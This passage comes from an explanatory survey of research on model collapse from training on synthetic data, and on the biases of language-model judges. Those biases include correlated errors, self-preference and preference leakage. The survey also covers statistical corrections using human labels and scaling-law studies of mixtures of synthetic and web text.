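Kazdan and colleagues conclude in their conference summary that collapse is unlikely to constrain future models, because nobody will delete human data on a large scale. That is plausible for the web as a whole, but a training set is only a selection from the web, and a developer's filters can exclude human-written pages that are still online. The theorems on accumulation cover only data that stays in the training pool.

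### How to weight real and synthetic data

Sometimes a developer cannot keep old human data, for instance because privacy law limits how long a company may store it. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) study this case in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*. In every generation, the developer collects n new real examples, generates m synthetic ones from the previous model, and discards the data from earlier generations. The developer must then choose how much weight w to give the real examples as a group.

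For the mean of a bell curve with variance σ², the error V settles at the value that satisfies

V = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²(V + σ²/m)

The first term is the sampling error of the new real data. The second combines the error inherited from the previous model with the sampling error of its output. If k = n/m is the number of real examples per synthetic one, the weight that makes V smallest is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

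With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, w*, the weight on the real data, is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Mixing the two sets without weighting would give the real data a weight of 0.5. The difference between these weights grows when most of the data is synthetic. The errors in this table are relative to those of a model trained only on the newest real examples.

| Synthetic examples per real one | Real weight, plain mixing | Best real weight | Error, plain mixing | Error, best weight |
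|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 9% | 27% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

As in Alemohammad and colleagues' simulations, synthetic data helps by carrying over information from earlier real examples. With a fixed weight, the error levels off. If the developer could keep those real examples, the error would continue to fall as they accumulated.

He and colleagues derive the same formula for a broad class of regression models and for some estimates that assume no particular distribution. They tested it on simulated data and one table of real data, but not on language models. The method requires the developer to know which examples are synthetic, and its guarantees assume that the generator's errors are mostly random.

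### The claim that one real example is enough

In 2026, a paper in *Physical Review Letters* attracted press coverage for suggesting that much less real data could be enough. In *The internet is full of AI slop*, Caswell (2026) wrote in Tom's Guide that tiny amounts of human data might stop AI from degrading itself. The French site Techno-Science.net went further in *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), reporting that a single authentic human example among vast amounts of artificial data is enough, but noted that tests on large commercial models were still to come.

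*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Di Sarra and colleagues, preprint 2025) covers exponential families, which are statistical models that are completely determined by a limited set of averages. They include bell curves, the Poisson distribution for counts of random events, and the Ising model of interacting magnetic particles. The paper does not cover the neural networks behind chatbots.

Jangjoo and colleagues show that if such a model is repeatedly trained by maximum likelihood on its own output, it drifts into an extreme state it can't leave. In a simple Ising model, for example, all the particles end up pointing the same way. Adding one outside example to each round of training can prevent this, no matter how many generated examples are in the round.

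The number of generated examples, M, makes little difference because increasing it weakens two opposing effects equally. Each round, the real example pulls the model about 1/M of the way back to the truth, while random drift adds variance proportional to 1/M.

A simple case shows how little accuracy this guarantees. Suppose a developer knows the variance σ² of a bell curve and estimates its mean in each round from M generated values and one new real value. The expected squared error settles at

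σ² · (M + 1) / (2M + 1)

For large M, this is about σ²/2, which is the error from averaging two real observations. The error would grow without limit if the real value were left out, so the single example prevents collapse in that sense. But the model is far less accurate than one trained on a hundred real values.

Jangjoo and colleagues also found that developers can prevent collapse without outside data by using a prior or regularisation. A prior builds in an assumption about plausible parameter values, and regularisation penalises extreme ones. These methods keep the model away from extreme states, but they cannot supply facts that the data has lost.

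King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) mentions evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and says the team hopes to test larger models. In *Lost in Retraining*, written for the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, Foffano stresses that the models in the study differ from realistic neural networks. One technical obstacle is that the equations assume the data can determine every parameter, but in large networks many different parameter settings can produce the same output.

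### A stricter test for rare outcomes

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, reach a far more demanding conclusion. In their analysis, a developer adds μ human examples to the dataset for every synthetic one. The generator samples at a temperature T, and values below 1 make likely outcomes even more likely. If θ is the model's list of probabilities and θ₀ the human one, the model changes over time according to

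dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here τ(θ) is the distribution after the temperature adjustment and ε is the training error. The term τ(θ) − θ pulls the model towards its own distorted output, while μ(θ₀ − θ) pulls it back towards the human data. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) had found that without the second term, the model tends to end up producing either a few outcomes or a nearly even mixture of all of them.

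An earlier analysis of the same equation used ordinary Euclidean distance to measure how far a model was from its target, which becomes misleading when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose there are 10,000, and one distribution is spread evenly over the first half and another over the second half. They share no outcomes, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two such distributions has its maximum value of π/2 however many outcomes there are.

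With this measure, the ratio μ that guarantees stability depends heavily on δ, the probability of the rarest outcome in the human distribution. If the model stays close to that distribution, μ must be at least about 2/(Tδ²), where T is the temperature. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 per cent and the temperature is 1, training needs at least about 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one.

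This ratio is sufficient, but developers may need far less human data. At a temperature of 1 and with no training error, τ(θ) equals θ, and the equation returns the model to the human distribution for any μ above zero. The formula is more useful for showing that rarer outcomes, lower temperatures and larger training errors increase the need for human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. For image models, it finds that training is more stable when the first model is close to the human data.

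### Consistent errors and rare cases

The π²/6 bound relies on random errors, which partly cancel out across generations. Suppose instead that every model shifts its labels by the same amount b. Under accumulation, the total shift in generation n is

b · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This sum has no upper limit. The shift is 1.9b in the tenth generation and 4.2b in the hundredth, compared with 9b and 99b under replacement. Accumulation therefore slows the growth of a consistent error but does not stop it.

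The same happens when each generation favours typical output. If each generation samples from a bell curve with 90 per cent of the current variance, accumulation leaves 81 per cent of the original variance after ten rounds and 66 per cent after 100. Replacement leaves only 35 per cent after ten. This may help explain why Alemohammad and colleagues still saw quality and diversity fall when they kept their original photographs. But the decline can be too slow to matter over a few generations. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled their stories at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours likely words, accumulation still kept the loss from rising.

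Rare cases are also less secure than the average error suggests. Under accumulation, a corncrake in the original list of sightings always stays in the pool, but the species' share of the pool can change a great deal. The standard deviation of a species' eventual share is about 80 per cent of its original share if it was recorded once in the original list, and about 8 per cent if it was recorded 100 times.

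Such changes barely affect average loss. If corncrakes make up one in 1,000 sightings and a model gives them only a tenth of that probability, its average loss rises by about 0.0014. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests of different data mixes, losses were mostly between 1.1 and 1.4, so a change that small would be almost impossible to notice unless the researchers tested rare cases separately.

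## The view that the main danger is models judging models

The third view is that the most serious harm comes from circular reliance, as in the example of the wrongly dated treaty. Keeping all the human data does not prevent this reliance, because similar models can still label the answers and grade the result.

This danger can arise without model collapse, even when the generated text is as varied as human text and includes the rare cases. It can also arise within one generation, because a judge's error can affect the first model trained on its labels or tested by it.

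### How a score can rise faster than accuracy

Suppose a judge model marks answers to 100 questions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. A developer trains a student model on the judge's labels and compares it with a rival that was not trained on them.

| Model | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that match the judge's | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 70 | 5 | 75 |
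| Student after training | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| Rival | 90 | 4 | 84 |

Training helps the student get eight more questions right, but its score rises by 20 points. The other 12 points come from mistakes it now shares with the judge. The rival is the most accurate of the three, yet it scores below the trained student because the judge marks it wrong on the ten questions that the rival gets right and the judge gets wrong.

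Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Such a judge therefore becomes less useful as the models it grades catch up with it.

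### What agreement between judges is worth

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. If each of three judges is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

The vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If the judges instead err on exactly the same cases, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, even though they always agree. The table's middle row assumes that the judges share a verdict in 40 per cent of cases and decide independently in the rest.

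| Correlation between errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 52% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 71% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

As model judges' errors become more alike, the judges agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A developer without correct answers for comparison sees only the agreement. Repeated votes from one judge have the same problem. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of human and generated training data, takes 32 votes from a single judge on each pair of answers, but warns that consistent votes need not reflect human preferences.

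Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a real panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about this many independent ones:

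k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

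Using judges from different model families helped little. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. On two other sets of items, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, although a developer would need correct answers to identify that judge.

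Some of these items are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with a narrow human majority may not be wrong. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, because Kohli drew each human vote separately from the pooled labels, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

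### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues looked at two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would have given 13 and 33 per cent. People as well as models choose some wrong options more often than others, so part of the excess may come from the questions.

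Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A developer who picks a second judge because it comes from a different company may therefore gain almost no independence.

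Models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects grading. They measured it with

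κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5. The researchers' measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to each option.

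Nine judges then graded written answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

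Similarity also limits what a model can learn from another model's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. But among 130 public models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations, so to show that similarity itself causes the higher scores, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

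### Judges and their own answers

A judge and an author are most closely related when they are the same model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them. All three tended to choose their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time.

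Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, to test whether recognition leads to preference. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries, followed the same trend. The researchers regard this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

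*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for most such results. A judge that answered a question badly may also be bad at comparing answers to it, whoever wrote them. The researchers therefore took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model, and asked the judge again. In one test, a small Qwen judge gave its own inferior answers an average vote of about 38 per cent and other models' inferior answers about 33 per cent, so only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

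Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for about 90 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, no self-preference remained, although that test relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. Some judges still favoured themselves on other tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, for instance, had a surplus of 23 points on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

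This reply weakens the claim that models favour their own answers, but it does little to reassure a developer who relies on model labels. If a judge is unreliable on questions it would get wrong, its labels are worst where the developer most needs a correction.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the average rank the other seven gave them, and the gap averaged 1.22 places. The table shows four of the models.

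| Judge | Average place of its answers, all judges | Places gained from its own judging | Comparisons its answer won in its own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer above the others, but the other judges also ranked that answer highly. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answer low, though not as low as the other judges did.

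Hiding the authors' names, a common safeguard, made almost no difference here. In a test on 200 of the questions, the average gain was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Judges probably respond to features of the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. The study shows that judges disagree in a predictable direction, but it can't yet show which judge is closest to medical opinion because the doctors' review of the answers isn't complete.

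### Judges and related models

Choosing a judge that is a different model from the same family removes only part of the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers by other models, so no judge evaluated its own answers. A family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges.

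A judge's measured bias towards its own model family depends on the comparison used. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, the Qwen judge appeared to have a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge almost none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, both judges had a bias of 7.6 points.

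Familiar wording, measured as low perplexity for the judge, may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges gave each token of an answer from their own family about twice the probability they gave each token of an answer from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent.

Training on generated data can create the same kind of relation between models from different families. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then used the three original models to compare the students' outputs.

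The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the rates that it and another judge give that student. The researchers calculate this for both judges and take the mean. If GPT-4o gives its student 60 per cent of wins, Gemini gives that student 40 per cent, and the results for Gemini's student mirror these, the score is 20 per cent. With students based on the model Mistral 7B, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair produced these average scores on two tests:

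| Relation between the judge and the generator of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator is itself a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, but a different series | 2.8% |

A single round of training produced the effect. It grew with the share of generated data, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared. But the pairing of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 gave scores close to zero. The figure for different series may also be low because the judges there were older and weaker. Since the score only compares judges with each other, it doesn't show which judge is overrating its student.

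The judges could not reliably recognise their students' text, but 82 per cent of the time a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from. The students had apparently picked up their teachers' style and formatting. In another test, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style.

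When the generators only chose between pairs of answers, and the students learned from those choices, the score was 5.2 per cent. In this experiment, a model passed on much more of its preferences by writing the training data than by labelling it. This complicates the view that judging is the main danger, although a small effect on style doesn't rule out shared factual errors in the labels.

Research on model judges also uses related models as judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B grades some models during training and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and stronger grader from the same series, evaluates the results. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because different families learn from much of the same text.

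### How human labels compare

Human labels have faults too. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found ChatGPT more accurate than crowd workers at labelling tweets and news articles. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained researchers agreed on only 66.5 per cent of 400 comparisons, after the team excluded a third annotator for poor-quality work. People can also share prejudices, and some crowd workers use chatbots to do the labelling.

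A model judge can agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study in which models provide both the training rewards and the test scores, compares the test judge with human raters on 150 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.786 against the human ratings, while the people scored 0.807 against each other. The judge ranked the responses much as people did, but rated some kinds of harmful response as milder. A developer could therefore use it to track changes during training, but not to decide whether the final level of harm is acceptable.

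For large datasets, the pattern of errors can matter more than the error rate. If five people are each right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time stays at 85 per cent if every further judge repeats its mistakes. Real people's errors are not fully independent, so adding people helps less than this example suggests, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of the model that wrote the data.

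### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Developers can combine the low cost of model labels with a small human check. Suppose a judge approves 70 per cent of 10,000 answers. People then label a random sample of 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| Human label | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

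In this sample, the judge approves 67 per cent of the answers and people approve 60 per cent, so the judge is 7 points too generous. Subtracting 7 points from its overall figure gives an estimate of 63 per cent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general form:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ · (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

The example uses λ = 1, but developers can adjust λ to reduce the uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 68 per cent, compared with 53 to 67 per cent using the 200 human labels alone. Adding the judge's 10,000 labels therefore makes the estimate about as precise as 370 human labels would. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model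 it grades.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different formula:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true share of right answers, p is the share of all answers the judge approves, q₁ is the share of right answers it approves, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. In the sample, q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.75, so the estimate of θ is 0.45/0.70, or about 64 per cent. The method works even if the share of right answers in the human sample differs from the share in the full set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

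That condition fails when a judge favours related models. Suppose two models are both right 60 per cent of the time, and the judge approves 95 per cent of right answers from either. If it also approves 25 per cent of wrong answers from an unrelated model and 40 per cent of those from its own student, it would approve 67 per cent of the unrelated model's answers and 73 per cent of the student's. Correcting both figures with error rates measured on the unrelated model gives estimates of 60 and 69 per cent, which widens the student's false lead from 6 points to 9. Fiedler found a real case with biology questions, where reusing a correction led to high confidence that the wrong model was better. Developers therefore need human labels for each model they compare.

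A random sample can also miss rare errors. If a mistake affects one answer in 1,000, a sample of 200 answers has an 82 per cent chance of containing none. To find such mistakes, developers need to choose some cases deliberately, such as questions about obscure subjects or answers on which judges disagree.

These corrections give a better estimate of the overall success rate, but they don't identify which of the judge's other approvals are wrong. A reward model trained on the uncorrected labels would still learn the judge's mistakes. Some researchers therefore use human examples to change the judge. Li and colleagues tried five ways to reduce a GPT-4 judge's bias towards its student models. Telling the judge about the problem did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

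*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a similar fix for judges of academic writing. Standard judges preferred sections written by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to the human experts' originals in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, so training on their verdicts would have moved models further from expert writing. The researchers then adjusted the grading criteria using a set of good human-written sections, and on new papers the judge scored the human sections higher. The method depends on the experts' sections being better. This is plausible for carefully selected papers but would need checking in fields where models now write as well as specialists.

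## Whether the degradation experiments resemble real model development

Researchers have disagreed about whether the same results on generated data show collapse, partly because they use the term differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan, Arulandu and Koyejo (2025) distinguish the meanings that different papers give "model collapse", then ask which experiments resemble the way companies train their largest models. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Position* in 2026 under a new title about multiple definitions and unrealistic assumptions.

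### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Many papers never stated a definition, so the researchers inferred one from what those papers measured. The definitions form three groups, illustrated here with models that learn from each other's lists of bird sightings.

| Group | What counts as collapse | In the lists of sightings |
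|---|---|---|
| Rising loss | Loss on real data rises sharply | The model soon predicts real sightings very badly |
| Rising loss | Loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | It predicts them slightly worse |
| Rising loss | Loss keeps rising without limit | It gets worse in every generation |
| Distorted distribution | Variety shrinks towards zero | Nearly every entry is a robin |
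| Distorted distribution | Whole clusters vanish or blur together | Owls disappear, or merge with hawks |
| Distorted distribution | Rare cases vanish | There are no more corncrakes |
| Distorted distribution | Invented cases appear | The list includes birds that don't exist |
| Changed scaling | More data helps less than it should | Doubling the list brings little improvement |

Two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same chart because they defined collapse differently. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept their original photographs and added generated faces, a standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that accumulating data had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

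Results in a single paper can also fit different definitions of collapse. In the 2023 preprint of Shumailov and colleagues' study, as Schaeffer and colleagues read its chart, the language model's perplexity rises at first and then settles 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. This doesn't meet the definition of collapse as endlessly rising loss. But later models also wrote text the first model would never have produced, which meets the definition based on invented cases. In the paper's bell-curve proof, loss does rise endlessly, but because the mean drifts, not because the tails vanish.

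### How two opposite claims can both be true

Dohmatob and colleagues prove for regression that any constant share of synthetic data causes collapse, by which they mean that more data eventually stops reducing the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that accumulating data avoids collapse, by which they mean that the error stays below a fixed limit. Both results can hold because an error can stay below a limit without falling towards zero.

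Under the accumulation theorem, a developer has ten times as much data after ten generations as at the start, but the error is 1.55 times the first model's. If people had labelled all ten batches, the error would have fallen to about a tenth of the first model's, so the accumulated data gives roughly 15 times the error of the same amount of real data. The theorem's limit on the error can reassure a developer who fears that models will become useless, but the extra data the developer paid for has not improved the model.

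The two theorems also assume different errors in the generated data, consistent ones in the first case and random ones in the second.

### The realism test

Schaeffer and colleagues judge experiments by how well they match five trends in the pre-training of leading models. Developers use more computing power and more data with each generation. Meta's first three Llama generations, for example, used 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Data quality improves as filters and generators get better. Generated text is added to the human text on the web instead of replacing it, so the human share falls.

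Experiments that discard all earlier data are a poor match for real model development, but so are the assumptions behind some reassuring results. One proof that models can avoid collapse assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, so that it can't move far from a good starting point. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model that a company had trained this way rather than from scratch. Another proof, for a method that edits the existing data a little in each generation, assumes that the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion from one generation to the next. When the method's proposers tried it with GPT-2, the number fell only slightly.

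### How slow total collapse would be

The researchers also ask how long collapse would take. In the simplest model, where each generation copies the frequencies in a random sample of D items, they give the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains as proportional to

D · H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy of the original data, which is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. They assume that the stock of public text is about a quadrillion tokens and conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

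When there are many possible outcomes, this formula overstates the time. Each entry in a list is a copy of some entry in the previous list. A standard result from population genetics is that all D entries will descend from a single original entry after about 2D generations on average, however many species the first list contained. The correction makes no practical difference, because 2D is still two quadrillion generations.

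Rare cases can start to disappear after a single generation, however, so the time to total collapse is a poor guide to how soon that happens. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose rare cases and some whole clusters of real data, though they don't know how many or how quickly. They forecast that scaling laws may change, but that loss will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit.

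### Objections to the forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues based their forecast on judgement, giving more weight to studies they consider realistic. They don't publish the weights, so readers can't check how much the conclusion depends on them. Three of the four also co-wrote the study by Kazdan and colleagues on accumulating data, one of the set-ups they consider realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that others may find their conditions inaccurate or likely to change.

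Some conditions are also less reassuring than others. Better filters raise average data quality, but a filter that keeps 8 per cent of the web can remove rare material faster than any generator would. Developers do sometimes continue training an existing model, as NVIDIA did with its translated Indic text.

The largest gap is post-training, which the researchers set aside because mistakes in pre-training cost the most. In reinforcement learning, a developer typically trains a model on its own newest answers and then discards them. This is closer to the *replace* set-up than to accumulation, although the rewards can bring in outside information. An argument based on human-written pages staying online doesn't apply to this stage.

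### One round of training at a larger scale

Most collapse experiments use tiny models or brief fine-tuning. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (EMNLP 2025) tests a single generation of training on synthetic text at a far larger scale. Researchers from Meta, Virginia Tech and elsewhere trained over 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrased web pages in clear, encyclopaedic English, turned web pages into questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters based on keywords or outlines from the web. The researchers compared each kind of synthetic text, alone and in mixtures, with ordinary web text.

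Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of encyclopaedic rephrasings was consistently about 30 per cent. For question-and-answer rephrasings, the best share fell from about 50 per cent in small runs towards 30 per cent in larger ones.

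Textbook-style text did worse than rephrased text. Training on it alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with two-thirds textbook-style text also did worse than web text, and a mixture with one-third did better only after about 20 billion tokens. In small runs, the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5 per cent. The researchers regard this as the pattern that collapse theory predicts. Rephrased text probably does better because it is more closely grounded in human writing.

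To estimate what would happen with more data, the researchers fitted the curve

L(D) = B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, D is the number of tokens and E is the level at which the loss would stop falling. The curve, fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 per cent. In a version that also included model size, every mixture with synthetic text had a lower estimated E than web text alone. If even a small synthetic share always harmed models in the long run, E should have been higher. But E describes infinitely large models trained on infinite data, so models of up to 3 billion parameters are a weak basis for estimating it. The fitted curves also suggest that larger models tolerate a high synthetic share less well.

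The comparison favours synthetic data in one respect, because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting a messy page also cleans it. A developer who already filters heavily might gain much less than a factor of 5.

Larger generators were not reliably better. Among Llama 3 models, the 8-billion-parameter generator produced more useful text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one brought no further improvement, and its encyclopaedic rephrasings were consistently worse. Niklaus and colleagues, who measured benchmark scores instead of loss, had found no clear gain beyond 1 billion parameters with a simple instruction. Both studies therefore suggest that the gains from a larger generator stop early, though they differ on the size at which this happens.

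The generated text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web text, but the researchers evaluated their models mainly by average loss on collections of English text. They also trained only one generation of models, so they did not test the degradation over repeated generations that concerns Shumailov and colleagues.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Two other studies of a single round find steady gains that eventually shrink. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), researchers started with only 200 million tokens of web text and trained a 300-million-parameter model with up to 32 rephrasings of each document. Loss on real text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then seemed to level off. The improvement was about the same as would be expected from 1.5 times as much real data.

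Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied post-training in mathematics. Their method, SynthLLM, extracts concepts from human web documents, recombines them across documents, and has open models write new questions and answers. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. After training on the full set, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models answered 60.0 and 71.3 per cent of questions correctly on MATH, a test of competition problems. Curves fitted to results from smaller datasets accurately predicted both scores.

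The study's best-known figures are extrapolated far beyond these experiments. Qin and colleagues predict that gains will diminish after about 300 billion tokens, and that the 8-billion-parameter model will approach its best performance at 1 trillion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion. The last figure is almost 900 times the size of their largest dataset. The formula also assumes that performance eventually plateaus, so the data can only determine where the plateau lies. At 4 trillion tokens, the curves put the smaller model ahead, at 84.4 per cent against 83.2, which is a good reason to distrust them so far beyond the data.

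Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, show why results at one scale may not hold at another. They prepared 23 versions of web data, 14 filtered and 9 containing or consisting of model-written text, and trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. For each version, they fitted

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

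where N is the number of parameters. Filtering and rewriting changed all five of the other numbers, often in opposing directions, so the curves for different datasets crossed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that training on one dataset gives a loss of 2.0 + 1.0/D^0.3 and training on another gives 1.9 + 1.3/D^0.3, with D in billions of tokens. At 10 billion tokens, the first dataset gives the lower loss (2.50 against 2.55). At 1,000 billion, the second does (2.06 against 2.13). A developer who tested only small runs would choose the first dataset, even though it gives worse results in a large run.

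Mixtures of natural and synthetic text did better than either alone, but the best ratio changed with scale. The ranking of filters also depended heavily on which collection of text the researchers used for testing. The fitted numbers did not always change as theories based on word frequencies predict, which is a reason not to apply the simple model in *A Tale of Tails* too literally. Several of the researchers also worked on *Demystifying Synthetic Data*, so the agreement about mixtures is not fully independent evidence. Still, the crossing curves are a reason for both sides not to extrapolate, whether from a collapsing model with 125 million parameters or from a healthy one with 3 billion.

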